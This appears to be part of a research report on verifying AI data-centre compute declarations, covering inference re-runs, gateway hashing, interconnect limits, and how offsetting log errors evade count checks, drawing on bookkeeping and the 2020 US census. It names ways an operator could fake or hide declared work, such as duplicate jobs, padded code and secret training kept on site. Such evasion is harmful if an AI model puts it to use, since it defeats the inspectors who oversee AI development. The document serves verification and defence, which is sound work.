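Re-running inference is harder than it sounds, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Baker and colleagues go through the causes and propose a remedy for each:

- A model often picks its next token at random. The operator would have to record the starting number of the random generator.
- In some mixture-of-experts models, the processing of one request depends on which others are in the same batch. The inspectors would have to re-run the whole batch.
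- Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Converting the model to whole-number arithmetic avoids most of this, provided that both sides handle overflow and rounding in the same way.
- Hardware faults occasionally change a result. These are so rare that the inspectors can simply repeat the calculation.

They conclude that exact repetition is feasible for inference. However, an operator that served a model in another format would have to change how it ran the model to take part.

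The operator would also have to store its customers' requests. Baker and colleagues estimate that this would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so the main objection is privacy. The operator could keep the data for only a few days, or keep only a random sample. To choose the sample, the operator would send inspectors a hash of each request and the inspectors would pick from the hashes, so that neither side could select convenient examples.

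#### Where the re-run takes place

The re-run needs model weights, code and customer data that the operator doesn't want to hand over. One solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and operate while the operator guards the room and controls what leaves it. The inspectors might learn only whether the check passed or failed. Scher and Thiergart say such mutually trusted computers would be hard to achieve.

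Cankaya's design uses at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, so the two sides don't have to trust the same machine. Every cluster receives the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they all produce the same one.

#### Work that passes a re-run but didn't happen

A successful re-run shows that the declared program produces the declared result. It doesn't show how much computing the operator spent on it.

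| Way of inflating the declared work | Why a simple re-run may miss it | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the same job twice | Both copies produce the right result | Search for identical or very similar jobs and limit how many are allowed |
| Adding unused calculations to the declared code | The result is the same with or without them | Review the code with a compiler and an AI model, and check whether the trained model is as capable as its claimed compute suggests |
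| Declaring a large model but predicting its answers more cheaply | The answers match | Require intermediate results from inside the model to match too |

Duplicate declarations could hide a lot of computing. If the operator in the example ran 10²⁴ operations of inference and listed them twice, the second copy would account for almost 700,000 chip-hours at the assumed 40%. Some repetition is normal because many customers ask similar questions, but an operator can usually store common results instead of recalculating them. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit duplicates rather than forbid them.

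They consider unused calculations the hardest of the three to detect. One remedy is to require a standard structure for training code, with one function to calculate the model's error, another to work out how to adjust the weights, and a third to make the adjustment. This leaves fewer places to hide them. But code that is easy to inspect may be slow, so an operator might also have to submit a fast version, and inspectors would check that both give similar results.

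Compute accounting and re-running depend on each other. Inspectors can trust the totals only if the declared work is genuine, and an operator with plenty of spare computing can more easily invent convincing results to support a false declaration. Using both checks limits the second problem, because inventing results would use chip-hours that the operator also has to explain.

### Hashing network traffic

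Inspectors can choose a fair sample only if the operator can't rewrite its records before the inspection. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, can secure the records in advance.

Baker and colleagues consider taps on the links between chips or servers. Each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples. Working out from these samples whether a cluster ran only its declared program is an unsolved problem.

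Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, move the tap to the edge of the data centre, where the traffic is much lighter. Their design works as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving the site passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites parts of the network messages that could carry hidden information, such as certain numbers in their headers, and evens out their timing.
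2. The gateway calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the inspectors. An optical splitter in the cable gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the operator has to put the matching data into a secure facility for checking.

The inspectors never see the data itself, but the operator can't change it afterwards without changing its hash. Cankaya's own draft adds a manifest, a list in which the operator states what each group of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request. The secure facility checks the manifest against the data and then re-runs the work. This process compares the operator's account with evidence from the gateway, record by record.

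A failed check can mean different things. If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, it has failed the test outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or there was a technical fault. Cankaya warns that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was an attempt to cheat or a random memory error, and that treating every fault as cheating would quickly destroy an agreement. The two sides would need to measure the normal fault rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate any mismatches beyond that rate.

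Nobody has yet built the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. They acknowledge that taps at the edge of the site prevent the export of results from secret work but don't directly prevent the work itself. If an operator trained a model in secret and kept it in the building, the hashes might contain no sign of it, but the chip-hours would still be missing from the accounts.

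### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical, without counting any operations, by limiting communication between groups of chips. During training, the chips have to exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights, after every batch. Inference needs far less communication between groups, because each group can hold a copy of the model and exchange only text with the outside world.

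Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. This requires physical access to the site and small changes to existing equipment, but inspectors don't need to see any code.

Under a hypothetical limit of 100 megabytes a second, 128 chips would have room to send 100,000 tokens a second, each wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, because that takes only 20 megabytes a second. A full set of gradients for a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes and would take two and a quarter hours to send. Sending a set at every step of a 100,000-step training run would take more than 25 years.

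The group could also train a model on its own, without using the slow link. At the speeds in the earlier example, 128 chips would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but they could still train small models or fine-tune larger ones. The limit also doesn't restrict what customers do with the models.

Better training methods are the main threat to this approach. If a new method cut the data exchanged in the example a hundredfold, the 25 years would shrink to about three months. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over many poorly connected groups of chips, makes verification harder in general. Inspectors might have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve, until the limit slowed ordinary inference.

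The interconnect limit also makes the accounting easier, because inspectors who only want to rule out a large training run can focus on the chips it doesn't cover. If the limit covered 8,000 of the 10,000 chips, the other 2,000 would have 1.44 million chip-hours a month. A 2% error in that total is 28,800 chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the original uncertainty.

### Are totals too coarse?

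Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the split between training and inference, are not enough to detect secret AI development or deployment. In the draft, Cankaya imagines an agreement under which countries keep their models' reasoning readable, use only approved models and ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. A site could account for every chip-hour and still break these rules, because an approved model uses the same amount of computing to write a thousand fraudulent messages as a thousand honest ones of the same length. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each pass through a model, so that inspectors can check the content of the work as well as its quantity.

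This is a strong objection to relying on totals alone, but Baker and colleagues propose combining them with separate tests that examine the declared models and data for forbidden content. The accounting is only meant to show that the operator declared everything. Without it, an operator could submit accurate records of 80% of its work, omit the rest and still pass the content tests.

How much the objection matters depends on the rule. For a ban on training runs above a certain size, the total chip-hours are close to what inspectors want to know, and a small remainder may be acceptable. For a ban on certain uses, even a complete account of the chip-hours reveals very little, and the evidence has to come from the requests themselves. Cankaya's own draft keeps resource accounting as an additional defence against evasion, so the disagreement is mostly about which check inspectors should rely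 on most.

Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of what the hardware cost and ideally less than 1%. Counting chip-hours needs little more than meters, cameras and access to the building, and could probably begin first. Nobody could trust the declarations without the re-running facilities, which are much further from ready.

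## How offsetting errors pass a count check

Two logs can have equal totals and still disagree about many records, because a lost record and a duplicated one cancel out in the count. Bookkeepers have the same problem with the trial balance, a list of all a company's account balances. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits should equal total credits.

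If total debits and credits differ, somebody made a mistake, but there may still be mistakes when they agree, as OpenStax's textbook chapter *Prepare a Trial Balance* warns. Some single errors leave the totals equal. AccountingTools' *Trial balance errors* describes a transaction entered twice, which adds the same amount to both sides. AAT Comment, a site for accounting technicians, describes a £100 cash purchase entered the wrong way round. The bank balance goes up by £100 instead of down, so it is £200 too high, but debits still equal credits.

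Bookkeepers call offsetting errors compensating errors. Accounting for Management's *Compensating errors* gives an example in which a bookkeeper credits too much to the sales account and debits the same excess to accounts receivable, the record of what customers owe. Both accounts are wrong, but the trial balance still agrees.

When a checker counts records, each one adds 1 to the total, so any lost record can cancel any duplicate. Some cancelling is almost certain whenever both kinds of error occur. AAT Comment calls the chances of offsetting errors "pretty low", which is reasonable for a ledger, where the two mistakes have to involve exactly the same amount.

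Auditors therefore look at errors one at a time as well as in total. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of the US securities regulator's staff and is not a binding rule, tells companies and auditors to do both. It accepts a 5% threshold as a starting point, but a smaller error can still matter, such as when it turns a loss into a profit or hides an unlawful transaction. The bulletin also warns about managers who misstate earnings by just less than the threshold. A count check with a known tolerance has the same weakness, because someone who knows that a 1% gap will pass can delete 0.9% of the records.

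### How often a faulty log passes

Take a program that copies a log of 10,000 records into a second log, losing some records and copying others twice. Let *L* be the number lost and *D* the number of extra copies. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 50. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare, unconnected events, and its variance equals its mean. The net difference between the logs is *D* − *L*, with

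mean = 50 − 50 = 0

variance = 50 + 50 = 100

standard deviation = √100 = 10

A check that allows a net difference of up to 10 records passes about 70% of the time, even though 100 records are wrong on average. With the computing grid's 1% tolerance, which is 100 records here, the check would almost never fail. Even if the program lost an average of 500 records and duplicated an average of 500, making about one record in ten wrong, a check with a tolerance of 10 would still pass about 26% of the time.

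Larger logs make a percentage tolerance weaker still. With the same error rates, a log of a million records has about 10,000 errors, but the standard deviation of the net difference is only 100, or 0.01% of the log. The number of errors grows in proportion to the log's size, while the typical net difference grows only with the square root of the number of errors.

The Poisson model overestimates how often errors pass the check when faults come in batches. If the program loses an average of five blocks of ten records and duplicates an average of five, the counts agree within a tolerance of 10 only about 37% of the time. The model underestimates how often errors pass when one cause produces both losses and duplicates. A program that replaces each failed record with a copy of its neighbour always has a net difference of zero. Something similar happened with the language model Amber, whose team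 replaced four unusable chunks of data with four repeats.

Repeating the check helps only if the errors are random. With independent Poisson errors each day, ten daily checks in a row would all pass about 3% of the time, while the neighbour-copying program would pass every day.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau measured offsetting errors in the 2020 census with a Post-Enumeration Survey, a second count of people in a sample of places. The bureau matched those people one by one with the census records. The survey covered people in households but excluded group housing, such as college dorms and prisons, and remote parts of Alaska.

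| From the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Data Quality Results* (2022) | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| Census count | 323.2 |
| Population estimated from the survey | 323.9 |
| Net difference | −0.78 (−0.24%) |
| People counted correctly | 305.1 |
| Omissions | 18.8 |
| Erroneous entries, of which 5.2 million were duplicates | 7.2 |
| Whole-person imputations | 10.85 |

An imputation is a person the bureau added to the count without having that person's details. Erroneous entries and imputations together almost cancel the omissions: in millions, 7.17 + 10.85 − 18.8 = −0.78. The U.S. Census Bureau's press release *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) gives the net error a standard error of 0.25%, so the net error isn't statistically different from zero.

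The census's 18.8 million omissions are people it didn't count correctly. Some of them were in the total as imputations, so the total lacked fewer than 18.8 million people. The bureau already knew how many people lived at the address for 8.99 million of the imputations. If all 10.85 million imputations stood for real people, about 8 million people were missing altogether. This minimum is ten times the net error.

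PRB's *Understanding Who Was Missed in the 2010 Census* reports that some people called that census very accurate because its net error was 0.01%, although it had 16 million omissions.

The bureau also estimates the population without using the census or the survey. This method, demographic analysis, uses records of births, deaths, migration and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. For 2020, its middle estimate implies a net undercount of 0.35%, close to the survey's figure. But as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains, demographic analysis can't measure omissions or duplicates, because it has no list of people to match. Both independent methods showed that the total was nearly right, but only the person-by-person comparison revealed the omissions and duplicates.

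### Smaller groups and shorter windows

Breaking a total into groups exposes errors that cancel out in the total. The census had a net undercount of 4.99% for Hispanic people and 3.30% for Black people, and a net overcount of 1.64% for non-Hispanic White people and 2.62% for Asian people. The National Academies consider such differences more worrying than the national figure, because the country uses the census to divide a fixed number of seats in the House of Representatives and fixed amounts of money.

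Errors can still cancel inside a group. Asian people had a net overcount, yet the survey estimated that 3.5% of them were omissions.

The same happens with time windows. The table uses the log of 10,000 records with about 50 lost and 50 duplicated. The checker splits the log into equal windows and adds up the count differences from each window, ignoring their signs.

| Number of windows | Records in each | Errors that show up, out of about 100 |
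|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 95 |

Short windows work only with a tolerance of zero. If the tolerance were one record per window, only about 2 of the 1,000 windows would raise an alarm. But two systems can put the same record in different windows, so a tolerance of zero is realistic only if the windows are long enough that few records fall near an edge. Longer windows leave more room for errors to cancel.

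### Control totals and hash totals

A control total is the sum of a field that matters in itself, such as chip-hours or tokens. It catches errors that leave the number of records unchanged or nearly so. In the grid test at Liverpool, two job counts differed by only one, but the total work differed by almost 1%.

In accounting, a hash total is the sum of a field that nobody would normally add up, such as job numbers, and is used only for comparison. Accidental errors can easily offset each other in a plain sum of job numbers. If the second log lacks jobs 1,041 and 1,058 but lists jobs 1,040 and 1,059 twice, the counts agree, and so do the sums, because both pairs add up to 2,099. If all four jobs used the same number of chip-hours, the control total agrees too.

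Adding up hashes of whole records, described earlier, closes this gap regardless of the records' order. Some programs combine the hashes with "exclusive or" instead of addition, which also ignores order but gives zero when it combines a number with itself. A log with record *x* twice would then match a log with record *y* twice, and the counts would also agree. A cheat could also search for a false set of records with the right sum. Calculating the hashes with a secret key prevents this, as long as the cheat doesn't have the key.

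Hash sums cannot have a tolerance, because the size of the difference between two sums does not show how many records differ. The checker can narrow the search by grouping records by a hash of their identifier and comparing one sum per group. With 1,000 groups of about 10 records, the 100 errors would affect about 95 groups, leaving roughly 950 records to match instead of 10,000. Grouping by identifier also avoids the problem of records near the edge of a time window.

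Comparing sums cannot reveal an error that both logs share. For example, HTCondor occasionally reports absurd resource figures, and a second log may copy one.

### Matching by identifier

Matching individual records reveals both the 50 lost records and the 50 duplicates, which cancel out in the total. The checker has to match in both directions and use each record only once. A program that only looks up each record of the first log in the second will find the losses but miss the duplicates, because each duplicate has a match.

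Bad identifiers also create false discrepancies. If a formatting difference stops 1% of pairs from matching in two perfect logs of 10,000 records each, 100 records seem to be missing from each log, and the gross difference is 200.

The census survey had to match people without a shared identifier. For 5.6% of the people in the 2020 survey, up from 1.9% in 2010, the bureau could not tell from its evidence whether they matched a census record and had to estimate the answer. The National Academies also describe matching errors in an earlier survey. Its original results showed a net undercount, while demographic analysis showed a slight overcount. Further work found that the survey had classed many duplicates as correct entries. (The report dates this to 2010 but refers to a book from 2004, so it probably means the 2000 census.) The disagreement between totals exposed the matching errors, which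 is a good reason to keep comparing totals even when individual records can be matched.

### Alarms in both directions

People who worry about missing records may set an alarm only for shortages. In the example of 10,000 records, an alarm that sounds only when the second log is more than 10 records short would stay silent about 85% of the time, compared with about 70% if it also sounded for a surplus of more than 10. A surplus is worth investigating even if duplicates seem harmless, because they can hide later losses. CERN once counted every job on its main batch system twice, which an alarm only for shortages would have missed.

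An alarm that triggers when a total is too high or too low still misses errors that cancel. If the checker has matched individual records, separate limits for losses and duplicates keep them from cancelling. If only totals are available, a running sum of the daily differences can reveal small, steady losses. A log that loses 8 records a day never exceeds a daily tolerance of 10, but after 30 days it is 240 records short. The running sum cannot detect a program that loses 8 records and duplicates 8 each day, because the daily difference is zero.

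### Random samples traced to the source

An auditor can also take a random sample of records and trace each one to its source, for example from a line in the billing table to the scheduler's entry for that job. Offsetting errors can't defeat this test, because each sampled record is right or wrong on its own. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, a sample of *n* includes at least one error with probability

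1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As with the sampled training steps earlier, if 1% of the records in a log are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The sample size needed barely depends on the length of the log, so 300 works almost as well for a log of a million records as for one of 10,000.

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 records makes an error rate above about 1% unlikely, but a log of 10,000 could still contain 100 wrong records, as many as in the Poisson example.

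The auditor also has to sample from both the log and the source. A sample from the log can't include records missing from it, so to find losses the auditor has to sample records from the source and look for each one in the log. With 50 losses in 10,000 records, a sample of 300 from the source would find at least one loss about 78% of the time, and reaching 95% would take a sample of about 600.

Tracing a record to its source does not catch duplicates, because each copy leads back to a genuine record. The auditor also has to search the log for a second copy of each sampled record. Fifty duplicated records make 100 rows that have a matching copy, so a sample of 300 rows from the log would then find at least one pair about 95% of the time.

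The census survey checked in both directions. To find omissions, the bureau searched the census records for the people it had interviewed. It also checked a sample of census records for entries that should not have been there.

If a few records account for most of the work, a plain random sample may miss them. Suppose ten of a cluster's 10,000 jobs used half of its chip-hours. A random sample of 300 jobs has only a 26% chance of including any of the ten. If an auditor instead picks 300 chip-hours at random and checks the job behind each one, about half of the picks will belong to the ten large jobs.

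### Estimating what both logs missed

Matching finds records that are in one log but not the other. It can't find records missing from both, but the overlap can be used to estimate how many there are. In this example, log A has 9,800 records, log B has 9,700, and 9,600 are in both.

| | In log B | Not in log B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In log A | 9,600 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Not in log A | 100 | Unknown | |
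| Total | 9,700 | | Unknown |

Log B has 9,600 of log A's 9,800 records, or 98.0%. If it also has 98.0% of all records, including those missing from log A, the true total is

9,800 × 9,700 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 9,902

The two logs together contain 9,900 distinct records (9,600 in both, 200 in only one and 100 in only the other), which gives an estimate of about two records missing from both. The Census Bureau estimates the population in essentially this way, using a method called dual-system estimation. It first removes duplicates, other erroneous entries and imputations, because the formula assumes that every record is genuine.

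The formula also assumes that the checker matches records correctly. If the checker missed 1% of the 9,600 genuine matches, the overlap would fall to 9,504 and the estimate would rise to 10,002, which is 100 too high.

Above all, the two logs must be independent, meaning that a record's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. The Census Bureau tries to ensure this by running the survey separately from the census. Its staff make a new list of addresses in the sampled blocks instead of using the census's list. Company logs are seldom kept this separate.

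#### When both logs share a blind spot

If another 500 requests went through an internal route that neither log covers, the three known numbers stay the same. The estimate is still 9,902, but the true total is about 10,402. No calculation with these two logs can reveal the missing 500.

A partial blind spot also distorts the estimate. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 records always reach both logs, while the other 1,000 come from an unreliable server and each log independently records half of them. Each log then has 9,500 records, and 9,250 are in both. The estimated total is 9,500 × 9,500 ÷ 9,250 ≈ 9,757, only 7 more than the 9,750 records that appear in at least one log, although both logs actually missed 250.

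If the checker knows which server each record came from, estimating each server's total separately solves the problem. For the unreliable server, 500 × 500 ÷ 250 gives the correct total of 1,000. The Census Bureau similarly divides the population into groups, for example by age, race and whether people rent or own their homes.

Grouping works only if the checker knows what makes some records harder to capture. Bell (1992) explains in *Using Information from Demographic Analysis in Post-Enumeration Survey Estimation* that the table has four unknowns and only three pieces of data, and that the assumption of independence fills the gap. He kept this assumption for women but replaced it for men, using the ratio of men to women from a third source, demographic analysis, to estimate the number of men.

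With the 1990 figures, this method gave significantly higher undercounts for Black men aged 20 and over and for other men aged 30 and over, probably because the census and the survey tended to miss the same men. Bell tried four versions of the method, and their results generally differed less from each other than from the estimate that assumed independence. The third source was therefore stronger evidence that the original estimate was too low than of exactly how low it was.

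A company can do the same with a third record that contains only a total. If a container service started 10,400 containers, one for each request, the estimate of 9,902 requests is too low by about 500.

Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. If a backup log records mainly what the primary log misses, the overlap is small, and the formula divides by the overlap. If the primary log has 9,000 of 10,000 records, and the backup has the missing 1,000 plus 1,000 of the others, the estimate is 9,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 18,000.

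### The six cases compared

The table lists the usual or proposed comparison of totals in each case. The tolerances range from zero to a factor of ten, largely because some figures are direct counts and others depend on assumptions. Errors can cancel even under a strict tolerance. Training examples have the strictest one in the table, and Amber's chunk count would still have passed. In the two cases about compute and chip-hours, errors can also cancel within a calculation, when one factor is too high and another is too low.

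| Case | Two records | Level of comparison | Tolerance | Errors that could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid jobs | Site's database and central repository | Job count per site and month, with a breakdown by submitting host | 1% | Jobs lost on the way and jobs stored twice |
| Requests and agent sessions | Gateway's log and monitor's log, or counts at successive stages | Count per time window | Set by engineers for each stream of messages at Uber; no published figure for AI monitoring | Missed requests and retries in the same window |
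| Training examples | Dataset's list and training log | Steps × batch size, or a list of chunks | Zero, after allowing for padding and dropped examples | Skipped data and repeated data |
| Training compute | Estimate from chip-hours and estimate from model size and tokens | One total per model | 30% for each estimate under the Commission's guidelines; a tenfold gap between them in the proposal by Erben and colleagues | Chip-hours left out and utilisation set too high |
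| Billed tokens | Customer's saved usage records and provider's bill | Total per time interval | No standard figure | Interrupted answers missing from the customer's log and cached input counted twice |
| Data-centre work | Operator's declaration and metered chip-hours | Total per site and period | Not yet agreed | Secret work and declared work that never happened |
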